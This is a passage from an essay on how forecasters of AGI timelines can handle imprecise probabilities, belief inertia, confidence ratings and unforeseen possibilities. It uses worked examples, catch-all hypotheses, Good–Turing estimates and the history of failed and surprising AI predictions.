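Excluding the extreme figures is not always enough. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves this for a coin of unknown bias, and a formula from Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, helps to show why. Suppose a committee member starts with a credence *g* that the next flip will be heads, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen *L* flips. After *n* real flips, of which *h* were heads, their credence in heads is

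(*L* × *g* + *h*) / (*L* + *n*).

Suppose the members' starting credences range from 30% to 70%, and the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. If no member has an *L* above 100, the range narrows to between 48% and 52%. But if *L* has no limit, some member started at 30% with an *L* of one million, and that member's credence has risen to only 30.02%. Members with a higher *L* move even less, so the range stays at 30% to 70%, which nobody who had watched the coin would take seriously.

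Vallinder criticizes the philosopher James Joyce's view that a person's set must contain every credence function that their evidence does not rule out. On this view the stubborn members must stay in the set, because coin flips cannot show that they are wrong. Vallinder argues that people who start with no evidence would have stubborn members in their sets for nearly every question, so inertia would affect almost all their beliefs. Joyce accepts inertia for the coin, because he thinks someone who knows nothing about it also does not know how the flips should change their mind.

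Bradley answers that people are almost never that ignorant. They can exclude, for example, a member who becomes nearly certain of tails every time the coin lands heads. Vallinder worries that each exclusion goes beyond the evidence, which Joyce gave up single numbers to avoid. This is a serious problem for Joyce's strict view. It matters much less to a forecaster who uses a range only because they cannot decide between 10% and 50%, since they can limit how stubborn the members are without contradicting their reason for using a range.

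AGI forecasters who use a very wide range of probabilities to express modesty risk being unable to learn from new evidence. A forecaster who sincerely says that the chance of AGI by 2030 could be anything from 0% to 100% cannot learn anything from METR's next set of results. Inertia may also be a problem when forecasters think of new possibilities. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that it can make a person's final beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence, even though the order should not matter.

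### A firm 30% and a loose 30%

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by weighting the figures in the range. The result is a probability over probabilities, or second-order probability.

Imagine two forecasters, Ana and Ben. Ana has a well-tested model that gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Ben has two models, one of which gives 10% and the other 50%, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ben's overall credence is

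0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

Ana and Ben would both pay up to £30 for the ticket that pays £100, so their bets today do not reveal any difference between them.

Then a study appears whose result is four times as likely if Ben's second model is right as if the first is. Ben's weights change from 50% each to 20% on the first model and 80% on the second, and his credence becomes

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%.

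The study has no bearing on Ana's model, so she stays at 30%. Had the result favoured Ben's first model by four to one, he would have dropped to 18%. Before the study both results were equally likely, and the average of 42% and 18% is 30%. Ben could therefore expect his estimate to change, but he couldn't predict whether it would rise or fall.

The difference can affect what they do. Suppose the ticket costs £35. Neither of them would buy it before the study, and Ana would not buy it afterwards either. Ben would buy it if the study raised his probability to 42%, and would then make an average profit of £7. There is a 50% chance of that, so seeing the study before deciding is worth £3.50 to Ben and nothing to Ana.

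In other respects Ben is much closer to Ana than to the committee. Weighting his two models gives him a single credence, so he knows whether to buy or sell the ticket at any price except £30. That protects him from Elga's bets, but it also means that his second-order probabilities cannot explain the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn. He still has to justify weighting the models 50% each and not 40% and 60%, and he might respond by giving a range of weights. If the weight on the second model could be anything from 20% to 80%, his credence would range from 18% to 42% before the study and from 30% to 48% after it.

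The same question arises for a committee whose range begins at exactly 10%. Forecasters could use ranges of ranges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's practical advice is to make the representation only as complicated as the problem requires. More layers also would not reveal anything that both of Ben's models leave out.

Ana's 30% is based on more relevant evidence, so it has more of what Keynes called weight. In *A Treatise on Probability*, he observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases its weight. Suppose Ben spends a year on research, concludes that his two models are wrong in opposite directions, and adopts Ana's. His credence is still 30%, but he has learned a great deal, and the next study will probably change it less.

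Firmness is only a rough guide to weight, because stubborn people are also firm. The committee member with an *L* of one million was firmer than Ana, despite never having seen the coin land. The width of a range is not a reliable guide either. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, a person may have plenty of evidence and still need a wide range. In AGI forecasting, two carefully tested models that contradict each other would have the same effect. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone how much evidence a forecaster has, so the forecaster has to describe it.

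### Stating confidence separately from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. If they can also estimate the probability of an outcome, they describe it with a likelihood term. The IPCC tells readers not to treat confidence as a probability, although in its 2007 report it had encouraged them to do so by defining "very high confidence" as at least a nine in ten chance of being correct.

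US intelligence agencies also distinguish confidence from likelihood. A 2015 directive setting their analytic standards defines seven likelihood terms that closely resemble the IPCC's but have different meanings.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
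| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance would call it "unlikely" on the American scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Neither scale has a term for a range of 10% to 50%, because each phrase covers a fixed band, however good the evidence is.

The directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. For example, some readers would take "We have low confidence that AGI is unlikely by 2030" to mean that AGI is likely, although the author may only have meant that the evidence is thin.

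Readers have trouble even with the likelihood terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they thought the terms were meant to convey. The volunteers tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. They did better when the sentences gave the numbers next to the words, and Budescu's team later found the same in a study covering 24 countries. AGI forecasters can easily give both, as in "unlikely (30%)".

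Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the common worry that exact probabilities mislead people who make national security decisions. Professionals who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information, than those who read verbal ones. But when professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. Numbers seem to help the people who read forecasts more reliably than the people who make them.

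The confidence terms are harder to define. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose splitting confidence into how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Ben's case shows why one word cannot express all three. Reasonable opinions might range from 10% to 50%, while the next study could move his estimate only as far as 18% or 42%. If no study were due, he would have no reason to change his estimate soon, but reasonable people would disagree just as much.

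Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two experiments on this division. In the first, each part of confidence had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the parts apart when they made political forecasts. Both results are encouraging, but people who can distinguish the parts may still rate them inaccurately. For example, a forecaster might say that new information will hardly change an estimate and then change it completely a month later.

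An AGI forecast in this form might look like this, with Ben's invented numbers:

AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2030 (30% probability). We have low confidence in this estimate because there are good measurements of progress on short software tasks but few on work that needs judgement. Well-informed people could reasonably give any figure from 10% to 50%. A study due next year should show whether progress in coding carries over to judgement. We expect to raise our estimate to about 42% if it does and lower it to about 18% if it doesn't.

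The forecast includes a single figure as well as a range, much as Lyon (2017) proposed when he added a best guess to the standard theory. One advantage is that people can score the single figure. The widely used Brier score, which Mahtani describes in *Imprecise Probabilities*, sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 0.09 if it does not. Forecasters can expect the lowest penalty if they report their real credence. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that no comparable score for ranges always gives forecasters a reason to prefer their honest range to every other. If Ben published only "10% to 50%", it would be hard to judge afterwards how well he had done.

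The low confidence rating doesn't justify treating the 30% as 20% or 50%. Readers should normally use the 30% if they have to decide today, unless they have evidence that Ben lacks. If delaying the decision for a year would do little harm, they should probably wait for the study.

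## Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Ben's 30%, his range and his low confidence rating all come from two models. To allow for an obstacle or a shortcut that both models leave out, he needs a way to reason about possibilities he can't describe.

### Unawareness and low probability

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from thinking it very unlikely or even impossible. The statistician Zabell (1992) points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that people may find an event quite plausible once it has happened, although they had never considered it before.

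Bayesian updating, the standard way of learning from evidence, does not correct for unawareness. It sets a person's new credence in a hypothesis to their old credence in the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by their old credence in the evidence, so it only moves credence among possibilities the person has already listed.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that one of two things will hold AGI back longest: a shortage of computing power (60%) or a lack of good training methods (40%). Then a result appears that is three times as likely if methods are the problem. Updating on it changes the credences to 33% for computing power and 67% for methods. If the real obstacle is a shortage of suitable training data, updating could never lead the forecaster to it, because the two credences would always add up to 100%.

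Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) illustrates the same limit with an example from chemistry. Someone measuring the melting point of the metal californium can use Bayes's theorem to turn thermometer readings into a probability for each possible melting point. But these probabilities depend on the assumption that californium has a melting point. It might instead turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually like glass. A timeline based on METR's time horizon depends on a similar assumption, that some horizon amounts to AGI.

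In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) say that a person is aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Early industrialists were unaware of the global greenhouse effect because they lacked the concept, but someone who forgets to consider their health when choosing a career also counts as unaware. For AGI forecasters, unawareness therefore includes unknown knowns, which a colleague might point out, as well as ideas that nobody has had.

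An overlooked possibility can also turn out to be good news. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers were not thinking about climate change, which is now one of the best reasons to have chosen hydropower over coal.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow. Expansion adds a possibility incompatible with everything on the forecaster's list. The forecaster might realise, for example, that a shortage of data could delay AGI the longest. Refinement splits possibilities already on the list. If the forecaster realises that the first AGI might cost more to run than the people it could replace, "AGI by 2031" splits into a cheap version and an expensive one. The forecast of the date may not change, but a company planning for the effects of AGI would want to know which version to expect.

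### Adding "something else" to the list

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested adding a category to risk analyses for all other scenarios, to cover those the analysts had not thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony had already discussed a similar category for scientific theories in 1970, and called it the catch-all hypothesis. John Earman, another philosopher who used it, noted that conversations with friends, idle speculation and even dreams constantly bring up new possibilities.

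Shimony thought the catch-all should start with a fairly high probability. According to the philosopher Salmon, he based this view on experience. Theories that serious scientists propose sometimes succeed, so they deserve some credence. But science is difficult, and the right theory has often been one that nobody had thought of when scientists were choosing among its rivals.

Besides choosing a starting probability for "something else", the forecaster must judge how likely a new result would be if "something else" were true. Suppose the forecaster's list now includes a catch-all at 20%. A company then trains a model with ten times the usual computing power and finds that it is hardly any better. The forecaster thinks this result had a 10% chance if the main obstacle is computing power and a 60% chance if it is methods. If the main obstacle is something unlisted, the forecaster can only guess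 how likely the result was. The last two columns give the updated credences for the two extreme guesses.

| What holds AGI back longest | Credence before | Chance of the result | Credence after, if "something else" made the result impossible | Credence after, if "something else" made it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 48% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Methods | 32% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
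| Something else | 20% | Unknown | 0% | 45% |

The credence in methods could end up anywhere between 44% and 80%. Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only the theories that people have formulated. After the result, methods are four times as likely as computing power, whatever the forecaster assumes about "something else". That ratio may be enough for a scientist deciding which theory to work on, but an AGI forecaster also needs the total credence in the listed obstacles, because the probability of a date depends on it.

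Sometimes a rough guess about the catch-all is good enough. Suppose a result has a 1% chance under each listed obstacle, and the forecaster guesses that it has a 10% chance under "something else". Observing that result raises the credence in "something else" from 20% to 71%. A result that fits nothing on the list is therefore a reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

The suspicion can still be wrong. In Salmon's simplified account, astronomers once had to choose between Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Earth circling the Sun. Galileo's observations of Venus contradicted Ptolemy. But if the Earth moved, the stars should have seemed to shift during the year, and astronomers saw no shift. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, fitted both observations. Salmon considers it the best theory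 available until Newton. But Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, and the stars were too far away for astronomers at the time to see the shift.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form an idea of all the other ways the world might be, but they accept a narrower "subjective catch-all" for what a person suspects they have left out. One of their examples is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government might prefer spraying in every outcome it can list and still decide against it. For example, it might expect to gain 10 units of benefit in the listed outcomes, which have a total probability of 80%, and to lose 50 units if something unlisted happens. On average, it would then lose 2 units.

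### Shackle's alternative to probability

The economist G. L. S. Shackle also wanted an entry for everything the analyst had not thought of, which he called the residual hypothesis, but he thought nobody could know what probability to give it. His solution was to stop using probabilities. In *Potential Surprise Theory*, the management scholar James Derbyshire (2026) argues that risk analysts should do the same.

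Shackle proposed asking how surprised a person would be if something happened, given how they see the world now. The answer, which he called potential surprise, runs from zero for something that seems perfectly possible to a maximum, say 10, for something that seems impossible. These figures don't have to add up to a fixed total. A forecaster could give zero to AGI by 2030, zero to AGI in the 2030s and zero to "something I haven't thought of". If a new possibility comes to mind, the forecaster can add it without changing the other figures.

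The same freedom makes the scale a poor guide to some decisions. A company might be able to spend £40 million on preparations that would save it £100 million if AGI arrives by 2030. If it goes by the average result, it should prepare at a probability of 60% but not at 30%. AGI by 2030 might have a potential surprise of zero in both cases, because a person need not be astonished by an event with a 30% chance. Shackle thought that people compare the most striking good and bad outcomes that seem plausible to them. Many boards of directors may think this way, but it would not help this company distinguish between the two probabilities.

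Derbyshire also objects that if analysts give the residual too little probability, they can make room for a newly discovered scenario only by lowering the probability of known ones. Policymakers might then neglect a known danger. But if the new scenario rules out the known ones, the probability of the known ones should fall. A forecaster who discovers a plausible route to AGI by 2030 should become less confident that AGI will arrive after 2040.

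Shackle's question is more useful for making the list. It leads a forecaster to ask what might prevent each outcome, and to imagine outcomes that nothing seems to prevent. The forecaster can then use probabilities to decide what to do about the outcomes on the list.

### Making room for a new possibility

A forecaster who started without a catch-all must take credence for a new possibility from the existing ones. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), develops a rule that reduces the credence of each existing possibility by the same proportion.

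Suppose the forecaster who gave 60% to computing power and 40% to methods realises that a shortage of data might be the main obstacle, and gives it 20%. That leaves 80% for the other two:

- computing power gets 0.8 × 60%, or 48%;
- methods get 0.8 × 40%, or 32%.

The ratio between them is still three to two. The rule seems sensible if thinking of data gives the forecaster no information about which of the other two obstacles matters more, but it doesn't help the forecaster choose the 20%.

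Steele and Stefánsson show that keeping the ratio can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a person whose partner claims to be working late sees the partner going into a best friend's house. The person concludes that the two are having an affair, until someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, because the secret visit has an innocent explanation. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio between the probabilities of an affair and a friendship to stay the same.

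When Einstein published the special theory of relativity, it similarly changed physicists' relative confidence in claims they had already been considering, such as the claim that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed.

Refinement can also change the ratio. Suppose a person with weak French and German is going to a cinema that shows films in those languages, and wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to them that the difficulty of the language also matters. They know the owner has simple tastes and so probably chose a film with simple language, which they associate with thrillers. This makes them more confident that the film is a thriller, although nobody has told them anything new about it.

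Suppose an AI forecaster thinks computing power is the main obstacle to AGI because a larger model scored much better on a test than a smaller one. A colleague then suggests that the test answers may have been in the larger model's training data. The scores are now weaker evidence for the forecaster's view, so the forecaster should shift some credence from computing power being the main obstacle to methods being the main obstacle.

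A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide each example into two steps, in which the person first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios between the old probabilities, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial because nothing new happens between the steps. The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster, because the ratios in these examples should change either way. The proportional rule is a reasonable default, but before using it a forecaster should check whether the new possibility offers another explanation of old evidence.

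### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

The philosopher Chloé de Canson thinks the standard theory can handle new possibilities without a special rule. As described in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024), the theory requires a rational person's credences to cover every way the world might be. Anyone who considers computing power and methods must therefore also have a credence in the catch-all "neither" from the start.

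On this view, apparent expansion is refinement, in which the forecaster learns to tell apart two possibilities that used to be lumped together. For example, the forecaster might begin with 48% for computing power, 32% for methods and 20% for "something else". After thinking of a shortage of data, they might give it 15 of the 20 percentage points and leave 5 for anything still unlisted. They can also change the other credences if, like the surprise party, the new possibility casts doubt on old evidence.

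Many philosophers had rejected this approach because they saw no principled way to assign a probability to a possibility whose content is unknown. De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without being able to describe it. For example, someone about to unwrap a book may have heard only of novels and poetry, but if they know that the friend who bought it loves experimental literature, they have good reason to think it is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many theories have failed may be confident that nobody has proposed the right one yet.

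De Canson adds that understanding a possibility doesn't make it easy to assign it a probability. A person with no training in physics who hears about two candidate theories may understand them no better than "something else". Someone who knows exactly what novels and poems are may have no idea which a friend is more likely to buy.

De Canson argues persuasively that we can assign a credence to a catch-all. But the credence in the book example depends on knowing something about the friend's taste, and the credence in the physics example depends on knowing something about the history of science. An AGI forecaster would similarly need to know something about how often unlisted factors matter.

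Steele and Stefánsson would object that some people have never suspected that their list is incomplete, and that giving those people a catch-all misdescribes how they think. That is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who has heard of unknown unknowns. The forecaster also doesn't need to grasp every way the world might be, because the claim "something not on this list will decide the date" is clear enough to anyone who has the list.

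### Counting causes seen only once

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. According to Zabell, Alan Turing noticed during the Second World War that it helps to count how many kinds have appeared once, how many twice, and so on. His colleague I. J. Good later published what people now call the Good–Turing estimate. It says the chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

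Suppose an engineering company has recorded the main cause of 40 delays, and six of those causes appear only once. The estimate is 6 ÷ 40, so about 15% of future delays should have causes that are not in the record. (The share should fall slowly as the record gets longer.)

If the delays could have happened in any order, each of the 40 was equally likely to be the last. The last delay had a new cause only if that cause appears just once among the 40. Six of the delays have such a cause, so the chance that the last one had a new cause is 6 in 40, and the chance for the next one should be about the same.

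Six is a small number, and the count could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would give estimates of 10% or 20%. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts causes. If it treats two of the six, late deliveries of processors and of memory chips, as the same cause, only four causes appear once and the estimate falls to 10%.

Zabell studied a related rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. If people know of *t* kinds before they start and then make *N* observations, De Morgan's rule gives the next observation a chance of 1 / (*N* + *t* + 1) of being a new kind. Zabell illustrates it with an urn that starts with one black ball and *t* balls of different colours. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. If they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour. The urn always contains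 exactly one black ball, so a new colour becomes less likely to appear as the number of balls grows.

If the company knew of ten causes before its record began, De Morgan's rule gives a new cause a chance of only 1 in 51, or 2%. Zabell also considers a version in which the black ball can be more likely to be drawn than any single coloured ball. If it counts as almost nine balls, the chance rises to 15%. Zabell shows that the rule has a deeper mathematical justification than De Morgan gave it, but that justification does not determine the black ball's weight, so the company would still have to estimate it from its record.

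Both methods assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, as if they were repeated draws from a stable source. That may be roughly true of delays in building a series of similar data centres, but it describes several years of AI research poorly, for at least three reasons. Researchers work on the obstacles they know about, so old causes of delay become less common and new ones may account for a growing share of delays. A new training method can remove some obstacles and create others. And AI systems are now speeding up the research, so a delay from ten years ago is not interchangeable with one today.

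Shackle had a similar worry about economic decisions. He called some of them "crucial" experiments because making them changes the circumstances in which they were made, so nobody can repeat them. Releasing a powerful AI system could easily be such a decision.

An AI company could still use the Good–Turing estimate for a few months of similar projects. The estimate would be much harder to defend for the date of AGI, because the causes of small delays are weak evidence of whether something unlisted could change that date by years. A record of delays also omits surprises that made projects finish early.

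### A credence that something unlisted decides the date

A forecaster can use past forecasts to better estimate the chance that a factor they have not considered will decide the date of a milestone. They first list the factors they have considered and define what would count as an unlisted factor deciding the date. They might require, for example, that it move the milestone by at least two years. They then find earlier technology forecasts that came with a similar list and count how often an unlisted factor decided the date.

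Suppose the forecaster finds 18 such forecasts, and an unlisted factor decided the date in four of them. A rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Zabell also describes, gives the chance that an unlisted factor will decide the date again as (4 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 25%. Adding the 1 and the 2 keeps the forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it has not happened in a small sample.

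The forecaster also needs to know in which direction the surprises went. In this example, unlisted shortcuts brought two milestones forward and unlisted obstacles delayed the other two. The forecaster therefore divides the 25% equally and estimates the chance of AGI in each case. (All the numbers are invented.)

| When AGI arrives | Listed factors decide (75%) | Unlisted shortcut decides (12.5%) | Unlisted obstacle decides (12.5%) | Overall chance |
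|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 5% | 40% | 0% | 8.75% |
| By the end of 2031 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| After 2040 or never | 10% | 0% | 50% | 13.75% |

The median is still the end of 2031, but very early and very late dates are both more likely than the listed factors suggest. If all four surprises had been delays, the forecaster would have had reason to move the median later. AI has had surprises in both directions, and some published AGI forecasts already include a numerical allowance for unlisted factors.

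The 25% estimate depends on judgments about whether each of the 18 forecasts resembles an AGI forecast, and whether an entry as broad as "technical problems" covered what happened. One person might count two unlisted factors and another six, which would give estimates of 15% and 35%. Famous failures are also easier to find than forecasts that quietly came true, so the forecaster should choose the forecasts before checking how they turned out.

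A forecaster who has no such record and relies on intuition may give the catch-all too little probability, as Derbyshire warns people tend to do. For example, someone may give a low probability of being late tomorrow, but then give probabilities that add up to more when asked separately about oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way. An AGI forecaster could separately estimate the probabilities of unlisted problems and shortcuts in hardware, methods, politics and business. These estimates could also be too high, so a large gap between their total and a single estimate for the whole catch-all is mainly a reason to reconsider.

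Forecasters can also use their own past revisions to allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a formal model of people who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet imagine. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) advises someone who expects to become aware of new possibilities to value an outcome as they expect their more aware self to value it. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If almost every factor that a forecaster has added over five years has pushed their median later, and they expect this to continue, they should move the median later now.

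When the forecaster thinks of a new factor, such as a shortage of data, they can move part of the 25% to it, but they should not assume that the list is now complete. If they keep adding important factors every few months, 25% was probably too low.

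## Unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen shortcuts in AI

A forecaster who allows for unforeseen developments still has to judge whether they are more likely to delay AGI or to bring it forward. Critics of early dates often think delay is clearly more likely, because AI researchers have run into unexpected difficulties many times before and will probably run into more on the way to AGI.

### The first-step fallacy

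The philosopher Dreyfus made an early version of this argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reviewed research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and thought he saw dramatic early success followed by sudden difficulties in each field.

Translation was his clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that translated well. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why so many people had thought one was close. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

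In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a first step will lead to the goal if one keeps going. Someone who climbs a hill, for example, has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) attributes a fuller wording to Bar-Hillel, in which AI researchers believe they are "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, and so count any improvement, however trivial, as progress.

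The fallacy is real, but avoiding it gives no reason to think AGI is further away. After a smooth first hour on an unfamiliar road, a driver can't conclude that the road leads to the coast or that it is blocked. To argue that AGI will come later than forecast, a critic needs further premises, and each has a weak point.

- AI researchers have often met obstacles they did not foresee. This is true, but they have also found shortcuts they did not foresee.
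- The remaining work is harder than the work already done. Bar-Hillel could support this for translation by pointing to particular sentences that defeated every program. Nobody has a complete list of what remains for AGI.
- The forecast does not already allow for such obstacles. Many forecasts extend a past trend, and obstacles slowed progress in the past too.

### Effort and insight

The critic's case is stronger if AGI needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, at least on projects they are not running themselves. Growth in the number of transistors on a chip is the extreme case of predictable grind, because many engineers' efforts average out to a smooth curve.

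Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. They saw no good way to estimate when someone would prove it, though its age suggested that a proof was not imminent. Predicting when someone will find an idea needed for AGI would be even harder, since mathematicians could at least state the Riemann hypothesis exactly.

Armstrong and Sotala complain that many forecasters assume AI will arrive once computers are fast enough, without showing that effort alone will be enough. That is fair, but someone who assumes that AGI needs an insight also needs to justify that assumption. Needing an insight makes the date unpredictable but not necessarily late. Armstrong and Sotala asked for forecasts with much more uncertainty.

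The Riemann hypothesis now illustrates the difference. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved it on 20 November 2026 while working with internal Claude models. A forecaster in 2012 could reasonably have given a very wide range of dates for the proof, but would have been wrong to conclude that it was many decades away because it needed an insight.

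AI has also made it harder to separate effort from insight. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematics problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments from mathematicians, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Some insights seem to consist of applying a known method where nobody expected it to work, and a machine can try known methods on a great many problems.

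Someone who knew that the model solved about 9% of such problems could have predicted the total quite well, though nobody could have predicted which of the 4,000 problems it would solve. Suppose, for illustration, that each idea that might lead to AGI has a 9% chance of working out in the next few years, independently of the others. If any one of ten such ideas would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 61%. If AGI needs two particular ideas, the chance that both work is below 1%. The claim that AGI needs an insight is therefore of little use to a forecaster without some idea of how many different insights would each be enough.

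### What the founders expected

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In their 1955 proposal, the organisers thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of a set of problems that included using language and forming concepts.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds the Dartmouth proposal more careful than its reputation suggests. The organisers knew that a computer can't simply search through every possibility, that everyday language differs from formal language, that machines would have to cope with randomness and errors, and that creativity would be hard to program. They underestimated these known unknowns.

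The organisers seem to have missed that people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult. Computers could already do calculations that took skilled people a long time, so the organisers had little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. Researchers later gave the name Moravec's paradox to the observation that abstract reasoning can take very little computation, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, take an enormous amount. As late as July 1966, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to have summer workers build a significant part of a visual system.

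Other predictions included deadlines. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Dreyfus compared such predictions with the results. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice. A computer did not beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

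Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". The Riemann hypothesis, which is certainly an interesting theorem in number theory, was proved 63 years after that date.

Some researchers foresaw difficulties. In 1955, two years before Simon's predictions, Newell wrote that the mechanisms he was suggesting for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. In 1960 Bar-Hillel discussed translating the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen to realise that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel concluded that good translation needs a vast amount of ordinary knowledge about the world, which he saw no way to give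 to a machine. Common-sense knowledge was a known unknown for Bar-Hillel when many of his colleagues had hardly considered it.

Dreyfus's criticism of the AI optimism of 1965 turned out to be right, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out how surprising this is. Anyone choosing between forecasters at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group, who had built computers and programming languages, over a philosopher with no background in AI.

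But Dreyfus was much less reliable about what could never work. He thought progress on the more human kinds of intelligence would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only prototype. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played ping-pong against people, and language models run on digital computers.

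Researchers got around many of the obstacles through a rival line of research. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and an idealised picture of the brain. Today's neural networks descend from the second. Dreyfus had found serious obstacles to the approach most researchers were taking, but he learned little from them about the other approach.

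### Barriers that fell early

Developers trained neural networks to predict text, using more and more data and computing power, and later trained them to work through a problem in steps before answering. The resulting models picked up much of the common-sense knowledge that earlier researchers had tried to program by hand, even though nobody ever wrote down all the facts about things like boxes and pens.

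*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes how the best models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Experts would score about 90%. Many tests that their designers expected to last for years became too easy within months.

Mathematics is the most striking case because it had looked like a particular weakness of AI. A few years ago, djbinder recalls, people mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early December 2026, according to djbinder, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of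 open problems within a few months.

Experts were no better prepared for unforeseen shortcuts than the Dartmouth group had been for unforeseen obstacles. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought one of OpenAI's October results was "complete science fiction".

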